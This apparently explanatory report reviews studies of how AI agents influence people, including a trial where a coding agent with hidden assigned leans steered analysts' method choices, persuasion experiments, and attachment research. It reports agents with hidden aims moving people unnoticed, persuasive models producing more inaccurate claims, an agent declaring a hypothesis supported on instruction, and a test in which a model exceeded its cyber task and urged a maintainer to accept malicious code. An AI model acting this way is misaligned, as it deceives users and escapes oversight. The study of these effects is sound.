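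The registry marks the experiment as completed but lists no paper, results or public data. Other research gives some reason to expect problems. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* (Genevsky, 2025) reports that people trusted each other less and cooperated less when they could see such scores, though the study doesn't attribute the scores to an AI. The economist Martin Abel found that workers thought AI evaluation less fair and less transparent than human evaluation, and that having the AI explicitly apply human criteria didn't improve their views. But the Minecraft workers whom Dong and colleagues put under a rule-based AI manager had no such complaint, so the reaction probably depends on what the AI is judging and how harshly.

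### Who decides what is good for the group?

Designing a planner to raise cooperation also means choosing what counts as a good result for the group. Koster and colleagues chose total earnings as the agent's goal. Total earnings were higher under their retrained agent than under the simpler rule, but players clearly preferred the rule. They judged it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and would rather have played with it again. Similarly, some groups might not want the kind of network McKee and colleagues' planner creates, in which free riders earn more than cooperators, however much cooperation it produces. The same training methods would also work with a goal that harms the people in the group.

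Players may have preferred the simpler rule because they wanted more equality, or because they wanted to know what the manager was doing. Koster and colleagues explained in plain words how the simpler rule worked, but deliberately told players under the agent only that the manager aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible.

One reply to the objection is that people can reject a planner's proposals, and McKee and colleagues point out that their participants could refuse every recommendation. This gave participants control over individual ties, but refusing a tie is different from refusing the planner or its goal. The researchers suggest that future experiments could let people opt out of dealing with the planner altogether.

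Another approach is to let the group vote. In an earlier study, *Human centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and others trained an AI system to design a rule for redistributing money that a majority would prefer. The rule compensated players who had started with less and penalised free riders, and it won the vote against a rule designed by humans.

Here the participants' votes set the goal, which answers much of the objection. But a majority's choice can still be unfair to a minority. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study describes groups in which one player received 10 coins a round and the other three sometimes received only 2 or 4. If the votes on the AI's rule came from groups like these, three poorer players could have outvoted a richer one on how to divide her money.

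People may also accept a machine's authority for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. *Algorithmic Leviathan or Individual Choice* reports experiments comparing punishment by fellow players with punishment by a computer that followed fixed rules. When reports of who had contributed were unreliable, participants became reluctant to punish anyone themselves. This reluctance may lead people to prefer the computer even when its information is just as unreliable. People who vote for an algorithmic enforcer may therefore trust it, or they may only want to avoid doing the punishing.

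It also matters when people vote, since they may feel differently about an agent after experiencing its decisions. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *AI, Work & Governance* describes an ongoing project in which participants first play under a human or an algorithmic manager that can punish them, and then choose between the two. In Bai and colleagues' second experiment, participants vote on whether to adopt AI scores before the game and again halfway through, and the software picks one member's vote at random to decide for the group. If people vote for the scores at the start and against them after ten rounds, their first vote was poor evidence of consent. In a related design, *AI Empowerment or AI Replacement*, participants choose between an AI that scores and punishes by itself and one that only suggests scores.

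## Who decides when an agent does an expert's work?

Professional analysts let an AI agent settle most of the method choices in an analysis they were responsible for. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trice in which a coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, and the 50 analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Unlike agents that divide money or rearrange networks, this one had no power over anybody. The analysts gave it instructions and could overrule it at any point.

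Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a trial testing the common assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. Anthropic also makes the agent used in the trial.

### The farm advisory trial

The analysts worked in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates a programme's effect. Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had joined its voluntary, subsidised advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. The service had to raise productivity by about 3 to 4% to be worth the money. Each analyst spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, a coding agent, and then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

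*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four points at which the analyst had to choose between two defensible options. One was the meaning of productivity, which the board hadn't defined. The shares in the last column come from a Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
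| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | The same for all, or by production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, or levels adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or all members | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares the change in enrolled farms after joining with the change in the other farms over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the productivity of the two groups directly and corrects for other differences between them. Each option measures something slightly different. If the advisers mainly help farmers cut costs, for example, yield per hectare won't capture the benefit. Weighting farms equally measures the service's effect on a typical farm, while weighting by production measures its effect on the cooperative's total harvest.

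For every analyst and every choice, including the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that choice and make the strongest case the data allowed. The instructions also forbade it to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and let it change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way. No analyst guessed that someone had set the agent's position in advance, according to a German report on the trial, KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

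### From 86% to 72 points

If the agent had no influence, analysts would still agree with it half the time, even if one option were much more popular. Suppose 80% of analysts prefer yield per hectare whatever the agent argues. Then 80% of analysts whose agent favours that measure will agree with their agent, compared with 20% of those whose agent favours the other measure, and the average is 50%.

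In the trial, analysts chose an option 86% of the time when their agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the alternative:

effect of the lean = 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, so the effect is large even at its lower end.

The 72 points measure the agent's influence better than the 86%, which includes choices that analysts would have made anyway. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, its lean determined 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option whichever way the coin fell. The agent's lean matched that option by chance in half of these cases, and this 14% plus the 72% makes up the 86%.

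Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the choices, the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

In 38 of the 200 choices, the analyst had already taken a side, and these cases are the better test of whether the agent could change people's minds. When the agent disagreed, 60% of the analysts switched, compared with 6% when it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 53 percentage points. With so few cases, the exact size is uncertain, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a gap this large.

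新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option at two of the four points. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

### How method choices settled the recommendation

The agent had less success when it argued directly for a recommendation. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, and when it favoured discontinuing the service, 36% did. The researchers had filed a plan for analysing four effects of the lean, with these results:

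| Effect of the agent's lean on | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four method choices | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Switching a side already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The last two effects could be real or due to chance, because 50 people are too few to reliably detect an effect of 17 points.

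When analysts reached the recommendation, they had little left to argue about, because they already had an estimate and the board had given them a threshold. But each of their earlier choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to push it across a threshold of 3 to 4%.

In an invented example, the service appears to raise yield per hectare by 5.5% but yield per unit of cost by only 1.5%. An analyst who uses the first measure will recommend a rollout, while one who uses the second will recommend closing the service. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and the agent doesn't need to mention the recommendation to either of them.

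In the trial, the four coin flips behind the method choices predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Because the flips were random, the analysts' skills or opinions can't explain the link.

The 82% figure is less certain. Herdağdelen and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, meaning they hadn't planned it. Analysts could also recommend a one-year trial of the service, and the published percentages suggest that about a quarter did. That would leave fewer than 40 clear recommendations, and the leans would have predicted about eight more of them correctly than the simple guess did.

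### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained in a questionnaire why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to look back at their conversation with the agent. Most remembered their choices accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

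Of the analysts, 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed every one of the agent's leans were about as confident in the result as those who had departed from at least one. The two groups averaged 71 and 73, respectively, on a scale where 0 meant a coin toss and 100 meant staking their professional reputation.

The analysts did not necessarily hide the agent's influence or fail to notice it. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people who find an argument convincing normally give the argument rather than its source. Some would also have thought of the same arguments themselves, since there are only so many good reasons for weighting farms equally, though this can't easily explain the nearly identical wording. 48% did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so many of them were aware that the agent had played a large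 part.

The answers show that a reader can't tell from an expert's explanation how the expert reached a decision. An explanation can be sound, sincere and in the expert's own voice, and still depend on the result of a coin toss. This matters wherever an expert's signature counts as proof of independent judgement.

Experts also overlook influences that have nothing to do with AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The prices influenced estate agents' judgements as much as students'. The students admitted the influence, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement. This denial is stronger evidence of a blind spot than omitting an AI agent from an answer about methods, because the estate agents had a chance to acknowledge the influence.

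### Was it deference?

Deference means letting another's judgement settle one's own decision. The researchers in this trial chose two defensible options, so following the agent was not an error. An analyst who saw little difference between them lost nothing by accepting a well-argued suggestion, and saved time. The analysts were also new to farming, so they had less knowledge to weigh against the agent's argument than they would have had in their own field.

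But the analysts didn't weigh the cases for both options. KIberblick quotes the researchers' view that the agent influenced them by "making the case for only one option". The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other, and the analysts often didn't ask. Whether they were persuaded or just went along, the coin toss determined which option they chose.

The trial can't show whether a human colleague would have had less influence, because every analyst in the randomised comparison worked with an agent and only the side the agent favoured varied. Analysts might also have sided, in most of their choices, with a confident co-worker who had already written the code and argued for one option. The 72 points therefore measure only the effect of which side the agent favoured.

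The cooperative was fictional and the data were synthetic, so nothing real depended on the outcome. An analyst who would defend a method in front of a real board may have given it up here. "Expert" also overstates some participants' experience. All had passed a test of causal inference and 90% called themselves proficient or expert, but nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), experience, education, self-rated skill and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between junior and veteran analysts.

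KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. Late registration weakens the guarantee that nobody fitted the plan to the data. It is unlikely to have produced the main result, which is a simple count with a huge effect. It would matter more for a borderline result such as the 17 points on the recommendation, where a small change in the analysis can move the p-value across the significance threshold.

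The instruction to take sides is a bigger obstacle to applying the result elsewhere, because ordinary agents aren't usually told to promote one method. They do have preferences, though. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An agent in ordinary use might argue less insistently for its favourites, but it would still tend to propose them first.

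### Did the agent reduce errors?

Analysts who worked with the agent made far fewer serious mistakes than those who worked without it, but the comparison was not randomised. According to 新智元, the researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 of them chose to work without AI.

| | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Serious errors of method or code | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
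| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

The gap in errors is wide enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, even with small numbers. But analysts who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one, for instance in how much they code or how seriously they take the task, and these differences may explain some of the gap. To find out how much, the researchers would have had to assign the agent at random.

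Another small experiment suggests that relying on an agent can also produce bad work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals the same agent and the same data-science test, which a large American company uses in hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The more expert participants tended to finish less, because they broke the task into parts and checked what the agent produced. Here too, participants chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated most may have been people who would have struggled anyway.

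This kind of checking catches errors, but it wouldn't have removed the agent's influence over the farm analysis, because a reviewer looking for mistakes in an estimate based on yield per hectare would find none.

### More instructions, less writing

People still seem to make most of the important decisions in everyday work with coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A language model read each session and credited every decision to the person or the agent.

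These figures are more consistent with the farm trial than they first appear. An analyst who reads the agent's case for difference-in-differences and tells it to go ahead has apparently made a planning decision. A transcript can show who made the decision, but only an experiment that varies the agent's advice can show whether the person would have decided differently given different advice.

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, ran a much larger experiment on how an agent changes the work. They randomly assigned 2,234 Americans to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both kinds of partner could send messages, write and edit text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace. The teams made 11,024 ads, and the researchers ran ads from both kinds of team on the social network X.

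People who worked with an agent behaved more like supervisors than people who worked with another person. Their teams exchanged 25% more messages about the task, especially suggestions, instructions and plans, and 18% fewer interpersonal messages. They also delegated 17% more work to their partner and made 62% fewer direct edits to the text.

Human–AI teams produced 50% more ads per worker than human teams, with better text but worse images. Better text brought more clicks and better images made each click cheaper, so the two kinds of team did about equally well overall. The ads from human–AI teams were also more alike.

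The researchers assigned partners at random, so working with an agent did cause this loss of variety. The evidence that delegation was the reason is weaker. People who delegated more produced more similar ads, but they chose how much to delegate, and a person with few ideas may both delegate more and produce less original work. The same caution applies to the finding that participants who correctly recognised their partner as an AI gave it more work.

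The ad makers could have rewritten every line. The agent in the farm trial argued for a particular option, but an agent can influence the result without arguing if its partner leaves the wording to it. The agent produces more of the result even though the person gives more of the orders.

### When many experts share one agent

A small bias in an agent's advice may barely matter in one analysis, but it can mislead a whole field if many analysts use the same agent. Researchers often treat agreement between independent teams as evidence that a method or conclusion is sound. If the teams all took the same agent's advice, their agreement is weaker evidence, because it is closer to one opinion than to several independent ones.

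Suppose ten teams each choose between two equally defensible methods. If they decide independently, with even odds, at least eight of them will end up on the same side about 11% of the time. If they all use an agent with the same lean and follow it 86% of the time, that probability rises to about 85%:

| | No shared lean | Same lean, followed 86% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten teams agree | 0.2% | 22% |
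| At least eight of ten agree | 11% | 85% |

An outsider who saw eight teams out of ten choose the same method would probably conclude that it was better. The teams might believe it too, since most could give good reasons for their choice without mentioning the agent.

The farm trial produced no false agreement, because the coin flips gave different analysts agents with different leans. The calculation also assumes that people would follow an agent's ordinary preferences as readily as they followed the assigned ones. Herdağdelen and colleagues still warn of a false consensus among teams that share a model, including teams that check whether AI systems are safe. In a post about a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises a similar concern that as AI takes over more research tasks, its characteristic choices could shape what whole fields believe about society.

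There is some evidence against this. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), two agents, Claude Code and Codex, each analysed the same data 20 times without human help to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Human researchers in 73 teams had already studied this question with those data. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

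This makes it less likely that agents will push every study towards a single method. But these agents could report dozens of models in each run, whereas the farm analysts had to settle on one option at each of the four points. An agent that tries many methods may still tend to choose the same one when it has to pick. The agents also showed signs of shared habits, as both departed from the human teams in the same direction when they combined several survey questions into one scale.

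Alizadeh and colleagues found a greater danger in the conclusions. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%, while the estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out the rule for turning estimates into a conclusion.

The farm trial showed the opposite pattern, with a strong influence on the methods and an uncertain one on the conclusion. The two tasks differ in how much the choice of method could change the result. Most of the immigration estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero whichever model produced them, so a biased agent had to misreport what they meant. At Greenfields, an honest choice between two good methods could change the answer.

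## Why do people follow an agent?

In the farm trial, the agent argued for one option, usually spoke first and wrote the code, so the trial can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of its role. Other experiments test one reason at a time. The evidence is strongest for argument. Language models change people's answers and opinions more than human persuaders do, mainly by giving people more information. A friendly manner makes people more attached to an AI system, but it is much less clear that it makes them follow the system's suggestions. In one unusual task, people gave up money merely because they believed an AI had predicted their choice.

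### Persuading people of right and wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz to test the effect of argument. The 1,242 American participants either took the quiz or tried to influence a quiz taker. Quiz takers worked alone, chatted with another participant, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Each of the ten questions had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one.

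The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive human persuaders each won £10, twice the basic fee, so both groups had a reason to try. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when it argued for the wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
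| With the model | 82.4% | 55.1% | 27.3 points |
| With a person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 15.6 points |

People who worked alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. The last column shows how much it mattered which side the persuader argued for, as the 72 points did in the farm trial. The effect is smaller here, probably because each question had a right answer that some people already knew, whereas the farm analysts chose between two defensible options.

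The model had its clearest advantage over human persuaders when it argued for wrong answers. It convinced quiz takers 46% of the time, compared with 35% for humans. When arguing for right answers, the model succeeded 89% of the time and human persuaders 85%, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the easiest questions. The model's overall lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each question after that, possibly because quiz takers noticed that their partner was sometimes wrong.

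The researchers gave the human persuaders the right answers to the factual questions too, so better knowledge of the answers can't explain the model's lead. But the model's messages were more than twice as long as the humans', and 91% of the people who chatted with it recognised it as an AI. Some of them may have trusted an AI to get trivia right without finding its reasons convincing.

### More information, less of it accurate

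The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied what makes an AI's arguments persuasive. In its largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model for about nine minutes.

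On average, a model moved people 9.4 points towards the side it argued for, compared with a control group. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained.

The researchers gave the models different instructions on how to persuade. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Tailoring the arguments to a participant's views and background added less than half a point, which is surprising given how much people worry about personalised propaganda.

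Instructions that produced more checkable claims also tended to produce more persuasion, at about 0.3 points per extra claim. But the claims became less accurate. Overall, 81% of them were mostly accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. The share was much lower when the most persuasive models tried to be informative:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other instructions |
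|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Training had a similar effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. This AI would move people 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, of which roughly six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

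The inaccurate claims seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, and there is little evidence that they persuade better than accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, its accuracy fell slightly but it became no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims instead of ten may run out of claims it can make accurately.

These comparisons can't prove that the amount of information caused the persuasion, because the instructions changed other things besides the number of claims. A later experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It matched AI models against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's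 views by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI models answered almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Under these limits, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place.

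This is the best evidence that an AI persuades by saying a lot. It doesn't separate the effect of length from that of speed, because the researchers limited both at once. It also doesn't explain why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. People might also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be worrying, because participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Their sense that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how inaccurate its claims were.

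### Does attachment make people follow?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), from the Institute and the University of Oxford, also tested whether a relationship with an AI gives it influence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the model with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity. Adding the vector made the model more like a companion that joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had its own experiences, while subtracting it made the model formal and tool-like.

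The researchers assigned the versions at random. They also randomly assigned half of the participants to talk about personal and emotional matters and the other half to talk about British politics. The table shows the differences on 100-point scales.

| What participants reported | Companion-like instead of tool-like | Personal topics instead of politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
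| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Being comfortable sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

Participants' enjoyment and attachment moved in different directions. In the first session, participants rated companion-like models 11 points more engaging than tool-like ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to four points. Over the same month, participants became sadder about the conversations ending, especially if they were talking to a companion-like model. About 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a companion-like model instead of a tool-like one, one additional person will show this pattern.

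To see whether attachment also changed what people did, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to their model at the end. This is a better test than a questionnaire because participants had to give up some of their time, and 44% did. On average, goodbyes were not significantly more common with the companion-like models than with the tool-like ones. They were most common with a moderately companion-like version and fairly common with the coldest one.

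Time spent together may matter more than warmth. In a second trial, 1,506 other people talked to a model only once, and the odds of a goodbye were about half as high as in the first. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two trials, though, so the participants may have differed in other ways.

Saying goodbye to an AI is also very different from following it. The reliance score is a closer measure because it covers acting on the AI's advice, as well as using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. A companion-like manner raised this score by only 2.7 points, while talking about personal matters raised it by 8.6. The topic of conversation therefore seems to affect reliance more than the AI's warmth does. Both figures are based on self-reports. A direct test would give people the same advice from either a warm model or a cold one, then compare how many people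 followed it.

In the coins task, people who felt closer to ChatGPT were not clearly more likely to follow its rule. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots but that the studies do not show true attachment or addiction. For now, it is more plausible that these bonds influence people indirectly, since someone who keeps returning to an AI gives it more chances to persuade them.

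### When an AI has predicted your choice

An AI can influence people without giving them arguments or advice. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) uses a task based on a thought experiment called Newcomb's paradox. Box A always contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. The participant can take both boxes or only Box B.

Before choosing, participants read that an AI system had already predicted their choice. Box B contained $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and was empty if it had predicted that they would take both. They didn't know the prediction, but they knew that nothing they did could change the box's contents.

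| | Box B contains $3 | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only Box B | $3 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever is in Box B, taking both boxes pays a dollar more. That is the causal way of reasoning, which treats the contents as fixed. But someone who thinks the AI is good at predicting people may reason differently: "If I take only Box B, the AI probably saw that coming, so the box is probably full." This is evidential reasoning, which treats one's own choice as a clue to the prediction. If q is the probability that the prediction is right, then on this view

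expected payoff of taking only Box B = 3q

expected payoff of taking both = 1 + 3(1 − q) = 4 − 3q

Taking only Box B looks better when q is above two thirds.

In the first experiment, 41% of participants took only Box B when they believed an AI had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, the shares were 42% to 45% with an AI and 15% with a random process. No AI had actually made a prediction, and the payoffs were the same in the AI and random conditions, so the difference isolates the effect of believing in a prediction. Chatting with a language model beforehand made no difference, so rapport is an unlikely explanation.

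Trust in the AI's accuracy can't fully explain the result either. On average, participants thought its predictions would be right about 62% of the time, which is below the two thirds at which taking only Box B starts to look better. People who took only Box B didn't rate the AI as significantly more accurate than people who took both boxes did. Naito and Shirado think the two groups differed in whether they saw their choice as tied to the prediction, and participants' explanations fit this.

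The effect weakened with experience but didn't disappear. In another experiment, people played five rounds and learned the result after each one. For some of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so taking only Box B never paid anything. In the last round, 31% of this group still took only Box B, about twice the share in the earlier random condition. As others switched to taking both boxes, the AI's prediction came true more often, although the AI had learned nothing about them.

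A prediction from a human expert had an even stronger effect than one from an AI. Naito and Shirado described three imaginary situations with the same structure to 303 people: a job interview, a coupon for mobile data and an application on a freelancing platform. People chose the equivalent of taking only Box B 11% of the time when nobody had made a prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 37% when a human expert had.

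Some participants' comments suggest this may be because they saw a human expert as a more acceptable or appropriate judge of what a person will do. That makes sense for a job interview, where people are used to an experienced interviewer assessing them. But the explanation is tentative, because the researchers didn't vary how acceptable the predictor seemed and no money depended on these answers. The result does suggest that the effect comes from believing that one's choice can be predicted, and that the predictor need not be an AI.

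It is less clear how often this matters outside the experiment. People there had a reason to care about the prediction, because it had determined what they could win from the boxes. A shopping agent that predicts what a customer will buy doesn't usually change what the product is worth to her. The closest real cases are probably those where someone acts on a prediction first, such as an employer using one to choose which applicants to interview.

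### From changing beliefs to changing actions

Most persuasion experiments measure opinions, but an agent that leads people has to change what they do. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (December 2026) asks "what can AI get people to do?" It summarises two years of research, including dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants.

The Institute's best evidence on whether AI can get people to act comes from real petitions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about causes such as child poverty and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Those who had talked about a cause were more likely to sign than those who had talked to an AI about something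 neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

AI models have also persuaded people to donate real money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports a fundraising experiment in which participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p and the AI increased it by about 21p.

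But the best way to change an opinion may not be the best way to get someone to act. In the second petition experiment, facts about the issue were among the most effective ways to change people's opinions, yet they raised signatures the least of the eight strategies:

| Strategy | Increase in signatures |
|---|---|
| All strategies combined | 23.7 points |
| Planning when and how to act | 21.2 points |
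| Building up from small commitments | 20.6 points |
| Facts about the issue | 16.2 points |

The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not generally those that won the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the two effects work on different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it and needed only prompting to sign. The evidence that the two effects are unrelated is fairly weak, because all the strategies raised signatures by similar amounts, so a link would have been hard to detect.

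In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that AI can persuade people but doubts that it will make as much difference as some claim. He argues that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk to an AI, whereas voters can end the conversation when they like.

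The cost of reaching people supports Simon's point. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching them, compared with $100 using traditional campaign methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but persuasion is still far from free.

The effects also fade. When the researchers recontacted participants five to ten months after the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

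The evidence fits Simon's claim about settled views less well. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders. Many may have held their original view only loosely, but the conversations clearly did more than strengthen existing agreement.

Simon's argument fits political campaigns better than it fits agents at work. A campaign has to find voters and keep them talking, while an employee with an AI manager or an analyst with a coding agent is already paying attention and often has to decide during the conversation. It also matters less at work if the persuasion fades, because a recommendation an analyst has submitted still stands after she forgets the argument for it, whereas a voter has to stay persuaded until election day.

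An agent can also find someone to persuade without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute describes an incident in its own tests in the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cyber security challenge went beyond its task and tried to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. One incident can't show how often such attempts succeed.

### The mechanisms side by side

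Several mechanisms can work at once. For example, an agent working with someone may be the first to propose an answer, hold its position, and give them more arguments than they can check. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that each mechanism works when the leader is an AI.

| Mechanism | Why people go along | Evidence for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rule respect | It is a rule, whoever set it | Good for harmless rules |
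| Social expectations | Others obey, or would disapprove of disobedience | Moderate |
| Felt closeness | The leader seems familiar | Weak |
| Signalling | The leader seems to know something they don't | Mostly from human leaders |
| Reciprocity | The leader cooperates, so they do too | Mixed |
| Control of the terms | The leader decides who meets whom or who gets what | Strong |
| Conformity | Several members say the same thing | Moderate |
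| Persistence | The leader doesn't move, so they do | Moderate |
| Deference | The leader proposes an option and they don't ask about others | Strong, but from one trial |
| Argument | The leader gives more reasons than a person could | Strong |
| Attachment | They want to return to the leader | Weak for following |
| Prediction | Their choice seems to be known already | Good, but in an unusual task |

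## When does an agent's influence become manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that works by hiding its aim or bypassing a person's reasoning. Whether an agent manipulates people doesn't depend on how much it influences them. An agent that completely changes a person's mind with accurate, relevant facts has persuaded her, while one that tries to frighten her with an invented danger has attempted manipulation even if she ignores it. Many cases fall in between. In the farm trial, for example, the agent had instructions not to lie, but the analysts didn't know that a coin flip had decided which method it would defend. In experiments where agents had hidden goals, they moved many people towards worse choices, and few of those people reported noticing.

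### Hidden aims, bypassed reasoning and exploited weaknesses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists everyday tactics commonly called manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, peer pressure and making someone doubt her own judgement. These tactics differ from rational persuasion, which offers reasons a person can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. Philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common.

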